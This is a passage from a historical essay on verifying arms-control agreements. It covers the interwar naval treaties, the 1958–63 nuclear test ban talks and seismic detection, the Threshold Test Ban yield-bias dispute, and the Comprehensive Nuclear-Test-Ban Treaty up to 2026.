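It is less clear how much of this the other powers detected. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, claims that Britain preferred not to look closely at the true size of the German battleship Bismarck, because the truth would have been awkward while the government was appeasing Hitler and might have obliged Britain to spend more on its own ships. The source is weak, and Joseph Maiolo's research suggests a more complicated story. *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo, 1996) studies the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy from 1936 to 1939, and its title suggests some suspicion. Maiolo also argues, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, that the Admiralty had more rational motives for making naval agreements with Hitler than earlier historians believed.

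Inspectors with measuring equipment could have helped if the Admiralty was deceived, but not if the government preferred not to know. In either case, the cheating made individual ships stronger but did not produce a hidden fleet.

Historians disagree about whether the treaties were worth having. Moretz quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who called them the most ineffective measures of their kind and the most dangerous to countries that kept them. Naval Gazing (2019) calls such criticism unfair, despite the extensive cheating. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. Navies also shifted some of their competition to training, which no treaty limited. In 1925 the Royal Navy opened a school of tactics under a cover name, partly because it could no longer count on having more ships than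 its rivals. According to Moretz, the US Navy quickly found out about the school.

The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The Washington treaty would have continued unless a party gave two years' notice, and the London treaty required a conference in 1935 to replace it. But Japan resented its second-class status and refused to extend either treaty, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* recounts. A new treaty in 1936 had escape clauses that let members exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so. Coe and Vaynman also attribute the collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan, although their theory is mainly about monitoring.

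Battleships were as hard to hide in 1936 as they had been in 1922, and they still took years to build. With better monitoring, Britain and the United States might have learned how overweight Japan's cruisers were, but Japan would still have refused to go on accepting three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them.

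## The test ban talks of 1958–1963

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground. Unlike a battleship, which stood for years in an open shipyard, an underground nuclear explosion is over in an instant, and often the only sign of it that reaches another country is a tremor much like a small earthquake. The three countries instead agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but let them continue underground.

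Radioactive fallout had made the question of a test ban urgent. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat, and a crew member died. In 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. Rainier showed that a country could avoid spreading fallout by testing underground, where it might also be able to test in secret.

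### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion in rock sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. To detect an explosion, a seismometer only has to register this pulse above the constant trembling of the ground. If several stations record when the pulse arrived, seismologists can work out where the explosion happened.

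Seismologists also have to identify whether an earthquake or an explosion caused the event. In 1958 the one accepted method was to look at the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others, so the ground should first move down at at least some stations. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore ruled out an explosion.

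The first movement is often too faint to read. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that P-waves commonly grow out of the background noise with no clear beginning. A station can therefore record an event well without helping to identify it. Even if all the recorded first movements are upward, the event may still be an earthquake, because the stations where the ground first moved downward may have missed that movement. Seismologists could recognise many earthquakes, but other events might have been either earthquakes or explosions.

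That remainder was large for small explosions, since about ten earthquakes a day send out waves as strong as Rainier's. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme and opposed a ban, at first announced that nobody had detected Rainier more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had picked up many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so its record was weak evidence without matching ones from other stations.

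### A network and a dispute about earthquakes

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev thought a test ban was a political matter, but he gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The experts saw few problems in detecting tests in the atmosphere, which produce sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, or in the ocean, where sound carries a long way. The size of the monitoring network depended on what was needed to detect underground tests.

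The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. Both sides recommended this network, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The remaining 10 per cent would need inspection, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and American experts at 100. The conference did not settle whether inspections would be automatic or subject to a veto.

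Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958, and the three governments suspended testing while they talked. Earlier that month, the United States had fired a series of underground tests as part of Operation Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet delegation that, according to data from those tests, the Geneva network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be distinguished from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

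Much of the ensuing dispute was about how large a tremor a given explosion makes. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means waves ten times larger. When Soviet and American experts met again in late 1959, they fitted different formulas to the same explosions, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reports. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, these were:

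- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas nearly agree for a 20-kiloton explosion, giving magnitudes of about 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changed the monitoring problem. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

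The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. They also objected to readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the seismic waves. The Americans insisted on using all the data. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. But he found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American delegation had no instructions to stress disagreement. With data from so few explosions, both sides could honestly interpret the evidence in ways that suited their governments.

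The American figures turned out to be much too pessimistic. Romney thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, whereas Richards and Zavales put the number at about 7,500. American experts believed that a magnitude of 4.75 meant an explosion of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet test site, where the rock is different. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be distinguished from a five-kiloton explosion. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, add that the Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years, although Soviet scientists had challenged the figures.

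Meanwhile, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve the Geneva network. The panel's first proposals, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, included using 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions. In March 1959 it concluded that the unmanned stations could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. In theory, this would have solved most of the problem. But it required about 35 extra stations for every manned post in those regions, with maintenance visits every month or two, and the Soviet government would have had to allow them.

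### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

The Berkner panel's proposals assumed that a country testing in secret would pack the bomb tightly into rock, where the explosion permanently deforms the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic signal. Decoupling means setting the bomb off in a large cavity instead. The blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would then produce the same signal as a one-kiloton explosion packed in rock.

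Latter opposed a test ban, and he and his colleagues had developed the theory at the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, one of the ban's most prominent opponents. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, also defended the theory when the experts met in 1959. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make almost no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. According to a letter from Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private and denied it in public sessions.

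Robert Bacher, another of the government's scientific advisers, estimated that a ten-kiloton explosion needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere 125 metres across. A country trying to cheat would have to dig this out and dispose of the material without anyone noticing.

Experiments supported the principle of decoupling but not the highest estimate of its effect, a 300-fold reduction in the seismic signal. Small British explosions of TNT in cavities seemed to confirm the principle in 1959. Project Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in 1960, also seemed to confirm it but indicated a reduction of less than 300-fold. The Berkner panel had already suggested that a factor of about ten was more likely. The United States then planned Project Dribble, a set of ordinary and decoupled explosions, and expected the cavity for a shot of only 0.1 kilotons to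 take a year to prepare and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity. Richards and Zavales conclude that decoupling appears much less effective and practical than it did in 1963.

Even the lower estimates mattered to people deciding on a treaty. If a network can't identify tests below five kilotons, a tenfold reduction in the signal hides a 50-kiloton test, provided the cheat can dig a big enough cavity. In July 1959 Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that decoupling might make 100 kilotons look like half a kiloton, and that about 1,715 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union were at least that strong. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Better seismometers could reduce the possibility of undetected cheating but never remove it, and Daley observes that opponents of a ban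 could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining possibility as disqualifying.

### What the Vela programme changed

The dispute also greatly increased funding for seismology. The Berkner panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on a field that had been receiving about $0.7 million in national support for basic research. The resulting programme, Vela, began in 1959 under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its network grew to about 125 standard stations around the world, and its researchers found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise.

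In 1962 Vela researchers corrected the estimated annual number of shallow Soviet earthquakes from 100 to about 40 above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 above magnitude 4. The United States now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year, and it demanded fewer inspections. Soviet negotiators said the new data showed that inspections were unnecessary.

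The Americans had overestimated the number of earthquakes, but some of the new results gave them good reason to doubt their instruments. A test in loose soil produced a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff, the volcanic rock at the Nevada site. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in salt in New Mexico. The signals were stronger than expected, but seismologists estimated the explosion's depth at about 130 km instead of 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake. They also misjudged its location badly enough that inspectors following a Soviet proposal would have searched the wrong area.

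A much better way of identifying explosions arrived just too late for the talks. Earthquakes send strong waves along the Earth's surface as well as P-waves, but explosions produce only weak surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and others compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions that had short-period waves of the same size. Most of the earthquakes had produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the maximum for the explosions. The Berkner panel had already estimated conservatively in 1959 that surface waves could be used to identify a quarter of events above five kilotons as earthquakes. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963.

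### Three inspections or seven

The two sides came closest to a wider agreement in the spring of 1960. They broadly agreed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, and to suspend the smaller tests while they worked together on detection. They left the length of the suspension and the number of inspections to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at the summit disappeared. The Soviet negotiators did not propose a number of inspections until July, and their number was far below the American one.

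| Date | Annual inspections in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12–20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 8–10, then 7; privately as few as 5 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle, no number proposed | None |

The United States wanted to inspect enough suspicious events to give the Soviet Union a serious risk of being caught, but did not plan to inspect them all. Suppose that 12 events in a year remained unidentified, and the Americans chose which to inspect at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of reaching it and seven would have a 58 per cent chance. If three were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would rise to about 62 and 95 per cent. Intelligence might improve these odds, but a team could also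 visit the right area and find nothing. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered somewhat on technical grounds, although no calculation could show how much risk was enough to deter a government.

There may also have been a misunderstanding. In December 1962 Khrushchev claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be acceptable. Dean denied it, and the American interpreter supported him.

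The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. In 1960 the Soviet negotiators wanted to allow an inspection only if seismologists could place the event within 200 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 8 km. Gnome would have escaped inspection under that condition. The Soviet side also wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at control posts. In 1962 neutral countries suggested letting an international commission choose which events to inspect, but the Western powers refused. By January 1963 the two sides were also discussing sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, of which the United States wanted at least seven and the Soviet Union offered three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough.

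Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add a single inspection, and that Western scientists were part of a plan to introduce spies. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear was reasonable, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer passing military secrets to the West. This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that the danger of letting inspectors in can prevent an agreement.

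### Why the treaty left out underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea. When American and British negotiators reached Moscow two weeks later, they asked again about a full ban, but he had withdrawn his earlier concessions on inspection. The three governments agreed on the text of a limited treaty within ten days and signed it on 5 August. The treaty provided for no control posts, inspectors or international organisation. Each side would rely on its own monitoring, which had already worked well for tests in the air. American acoustic sensors, for example, had identified the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

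The treaty roughly, but not exactly, banned what governments could monitor and left out what they could not. It banned tests in space and in inland waters, although in 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Defense Department official, had judged that both would be hard to detect. It also left out large underground tests, which were much easier to identify than small ones. In 1959 Brown had suggested limiting underground tests to 100 to 150 kilotons. If monitoring had been the only consideration, the governments might have added such a limit in 1963.

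Monitoring also doesn't explain when the treaty was made. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on tests in the ocean and the lower atmosphere in April 1959. Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban that relied on national monitoring in September 1961, and a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected all three offers. The final treaty was based on the 1962 draft. In Moscow the negotiators dropped a proposed article on peaceful explosions and bargained over the terms for withdrawal, but the histories of the talks mention no new instrument that had made the three environments easier to monitor in the meantime. Khrushchev's position had changed, and he no longer insisted that the ban come with a moratorium on underground tests.

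The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 helped change Khrushchev's mind by showing him and Kennedy how close they could come to nuclear war, but he went on rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June improved relations, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another motive. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese, who were preparing to test a bomb. There is less evidence about the opposition he faced at home, although Burr and Montford mention that the Soviet military had pressed him to resume testing in 1961.

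### Would better seismology have brought a full ban?

The politics-first reading explains the limited treaty well, but it is harder to judge whether it also explains the failure to agree on a full ban. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), attributes that failure to the disagreement over verifying an underground ban. This was a real obstacle. Kennedy wanted a full ban, largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, advised him that it would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. If American seismologists had been able to identify every explosion from abroad, Kennedy would not have needed the inspections that Khrushchev refused.

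Yet some American officials had considered how the talks should fail. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, one participant argues that a breakdown over controls would look far better to the public than one over general disarmament. In January 1959 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues that they should keep pursuing a full ban for public relations reasons even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms. This shows that the dispute over controls was useful to them, though it doesn't show that their technical doubts were false.

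The Senate would probably have been a bigger difficulty for Kennedy. A treaty needed a two-thirds majority, and Richards and Zavales think a full ban would have lacked enough support even if the two sides had agreed on inspections. Some opponents might have changed their minds if cheating had become impossible, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to keep testing. In April 1963 they argued that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority in nuclear weapons technology.

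Verification was probably one of two obstacles that each blocked a full test ban, so better seismology alone would not have been enough. The limited treaty avoided both because it needed no inspectors and let the weapons laboratories keep working. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States maintain an extensive underground testing programme, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Seismologists reached the 1963 standard for verification a few years later, but by then the nuclear powers were routinely testing underground, and no full ban followed.

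## Test bans after 1974: better seismology, uneven agreement

Seismologists kept improving their instruments after 1963, while the American and Soviet governments' interest in limiting underground tests rose and fell. The limits that governments accepted in the following decades were usually much looser than those their seismologists could have checked, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the main obstacle to tighter limits.

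### A limit chosen at a summit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned underground weapons tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that both governments wanted an agreement partly to strengthen détente, the easing of tension between them, and wanted the text ready before Nixon arrived. The negotiators left the yield limit blank, and the two leaders filled it in.

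The limit had some military effect. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, both countries had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade. But the limit would not take effect until 31 March 1976, according to a Department of State cable, so each side had 21 months to finish testing its bigger weapons.

A protocol to the treaty confined tests to designated sites and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed technical data for the two sides to exchange. The data included the geology of the sites and the yields of two calibration shots in each distinct testing area. Each side could compare the other's yields with its own seismic readings. However, the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the US Senate did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because of doubts about measuring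 Soviet tests. Both governments observed the limit anyway, but the United States lacked data that would have helped it measure those tests. The data might not have satisfied the doubters, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other declared.

### From magnitude to yield

To check a 150-kiloton limit, seismologists have to estimate how large an explosion was. They measure the P-wave at many stations, correct for distance and average the results to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. In the 1970s the Americans knew the yields of their own tests and a few French ones, so their formula suited the Nevada test site. For large explosions there, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

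log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the P-wave magnitude. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2. For these the right side is 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, which gives a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

This figure is far too high because the rock beneath the two countries' test sites differs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore produces a larger magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the bias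 and subtract it from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

| Bias subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 (the US government's value from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 | 150 kilotons |

Seismologists had several ways to estimate the bias without knowing the yield of any Soviet test. One was to use surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared P-waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-waves implied yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. Another method used the arrival times of P-waves, since hot rock slows them as well as weakening them.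 Soviet bulletins had published arrival times for earthquake waves at Semipalatinsk for decades, and these also implied a bias of about 0.45.

### The violation charges

American government scientists had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh complain that the government refused to accept it until 1977, and then chose a value of 0.2 when the evidence supported at least 0.4. Evernden was defending his own work, since he had done some of the original research, but the Office of Technology Assessment also reports that panels of seismologists repeatedly told the government to use a larger correction, and that the government raised its figure several times.

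When the correction was too small, the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (Heritage Foundation, 1984) treated Soviet violations as established and cited the treaty as a warning against signing agreements without ironclad verification. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Depending on the method used, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but the same method put roughly as many American tests above the limit. Random error makes this likely, because about half the estimates for tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be too high. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged about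 150 kilotons. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the Senate that the whole pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. This is strong evidence, since the laboratory had little reason to defend a limit on its own work.

The administration also argued that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown about two years after the treaty, so if the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit before then, it must have exceeded the limit afterward. But the Soviet Union may have started with smaller tests, or moved its large ones there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. It also offered to let Americans calibrate Semipalatinsk. Calibration would have improved the estimates of past tests too, so the offer would have been strange if the Soviet Union had cheated.

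These answers rule out tests several times over the limit but not small excesses. Even with a bias of 0.45, the five largest explosions in Evernden and Marsh's data averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suggest that the rock or the yield formula may explain this. That is plausible, because another 0.05 of bias would lower the average to about 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit. If the tests were 25 kilotons too large, the Soviet Union would probably have gained little from them. The treaty was verifiable by the standard of adequate verification.

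### Measuring at the test sites

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a few seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size. A station 255 km away clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tonnes, even while waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving.

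American scientists thus had the instruments on Soviet territory that their government had failed to obtain in 1963. The Soviet Union allowed them for a political reason. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined.

The administration wanted to measure Soviet tests with CORRTEX instead. The host country drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the visitors lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. The remaining length shows how fast the shock is spreading, which depends on the yield. The visitors have to survey the hole precisely, because a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

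CORRTEX was more accurate than the seismic methods then in official use, but seismologists could match its accuracy without attending every test. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the methods by the range that would contain the true yield 95 times in 100.

| Method | Uncertainty | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as officially described | Factor of 2 | 75–300 |
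| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | Factor of 1.5–1.6 | About 95–240 |
| Combined seismic methods at a calibrated site | Factor of 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX | Factor of 1.3 | 115–195 |

One or two CORRTEX measurements could provide the calibration, and seismometers could then measure the other tests. CORRTEX also could not detect a secret test, because it worked only if the host announced the test in advance. The administration still proposed using it for every test above 50 kilotons.

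The two governments tried the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismometers also recorded both explosions, so each side could check its seismic formula against a yield it had measured directly at the other's site. One later estimate from P-waves put the Soviet explosion at about 112 kilotons.

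Until then, outsiders had very little data for calibrating yield estimates. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions in the main testing area at Semipalatinsk, but found published information on the yield of only one, a 1965 blast to create a reservoir, which left a crater 204 metres in radius. Soviet engineers had published a rule that the radius in metres is 51 times the yield in kilotons to the power 1/3.4, which gives a yield of (204/51)^3.4, or about 111 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall also found that explosions in the south-west of the area produced P-wave magnitudes about 0.15 higher than equally strong ones in the north-east. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, that difference would change a yield estimate by about half, so even a well-chosen correction for the whole site could mislead.

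Soviet scientists then published the yields of some earlier tests. Ringdal (1989) found that estimates from Lg waves, which are seismic waves that travel through the Earth's crust, matched four of these yields much better than estimates from P-waves did. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports that seismologists by then knew the yields of tests at the main sites, thanks to Russian–American cooperation.

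The two governments agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990. According to FAS, the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with this outcome. The experiment probably did remove a real objection, but the two sides could have calibrated their test sites in the 1970s if they had been willing to admit each other's teams. They became willing only when the Cold War was ending.

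The limit itself is better evidence that monitoring wasn't the main constraint. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States could monitor a far lower one:

| Yield of a secret Soviet test | Could the United States detect and identify it? |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Yes, with high confidence, using stations outside the Soviet Union |
| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | With stations inside the country and strict rules against decoupling; most experts thought about 5 kilotons was achievable |
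| Below 1–2 kilotons | It might detect the test but could not be confident of identifying it |

The study suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons and lowering it as experience with the new stations grew. Instead, the two governments ratified a limit of 150 kilotons in 1990.

### Two decades of trials, then a full ban

A full test ban needed a worldwide seismic network, and scientists began designing one long before governments were ready to use it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. The group ran three large trials. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged measurements read from seismograms, such as arrival times and wave heights. In 1991 they also exchanged the recordings. From 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington, which located the events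 and distributed the results.

Over the same period, political interest in a full ban collapsed and then returned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had resumed talks in 1977, and the Soviet Union accepted seismic stations on its territory and inspections by consent. The talks lapsed in 1980 after relations worsened, and in 1982 Reagan decided not to resume them, but the experts continued their work. Daley cites this work as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, though he notes that the experts were working within an established arms control system. Their trials did not bring the governments back to negotiations, but when negotiations began, diplomats could adopt a network whose main parts scientists had already tested.

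Formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the United States had suspended its tests. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, writes that the talks made serious progress after countries agreed in 1995 to indefinitely extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed a few more tests first. The conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the final text in August 1996. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

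The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system has 321 planned stations, most of which now operate:

- 170 seismic stations, for explosions underground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, for sound travelling through the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations, for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere.
- 80 radionuclide stations, for radioactive particles and, at some of them, gases that leak from an explosion.

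The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and in many regions it can detect smaller ones. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was smaller than a kiloton. Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, claims that the network has never missed a confirmed test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tests that the network misses may go unconfirmed.

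Better monitoring cannot easily explain why the treaty came in 1996, more than 25 years after seismologists had met Washington's 1963 standard. Governments in the 1990s wanted more than that standard because they were trying to detect very small tests worldwide, but they agreed on the treaty before most of the monitoring network existed.

### The Senate's rejection

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Approval required a two-thirds majority. All but four Republicans voted against it. More than 60 senators from both parties had asked to postpone the vote, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

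Opponents argued mainly that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons to be sure they still worked. Supporters replied that the network and American intelligence would detect any test that mattered militarily. They also argued that a ban favoured the United States, which had carried out more than a thousand tests and could learn more than other countries from computer simulations.

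The National Academies examined both objections in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Their panel concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests, provided it paid for the necessary work. It also judged that a country could not confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons, even by decoupling, once the monitoring network was complete. A second report, in 2012, found that weapons maintenance and monitoring had both generally improved since then.

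These reports could not show that the treaty was perfectly verifiable, and a senator who thought even tiny secret tests were dangerous could accept all their findings and still vote no. But the technical case had become stronger on both disputed points, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

### Russia's withdrawal and the claims about China

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. He did not complain about verification, and Russia said it would keep its monitoring stations running. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

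In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and was using decoupling to hide its activities. China called the claims "outright lies". NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, searched the public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the Chinese test site.

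Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at the site, and that it resembled neither an earthquake nor mining. The organisation that runs the network confirmed that its station there had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. But the organisation said that nobody could confidently identify their cause from those data alone.

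Such a small event could be a decoupled test. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures imply that a fully decoupled explosion of about three kilotons produces a magnitude of only 3.0. That makes the American claim possible but not necessarily likely, because many harmless events are just as small. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a recent American experiment with conventional explosives was meant to make decoupled tests easier to spot.

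The countries also disagree about what the treaty forbids. It doesn't define "explosion", and NPR quotes Lewis as saying China and Russia may think it permits very small nuclear chain reactions. The United States says it permits none. Seismometers cannot settle that disagreement, and the smallest of these reactions might produce no detectable signal.

### What blocks entry into force

By August 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). It enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt.

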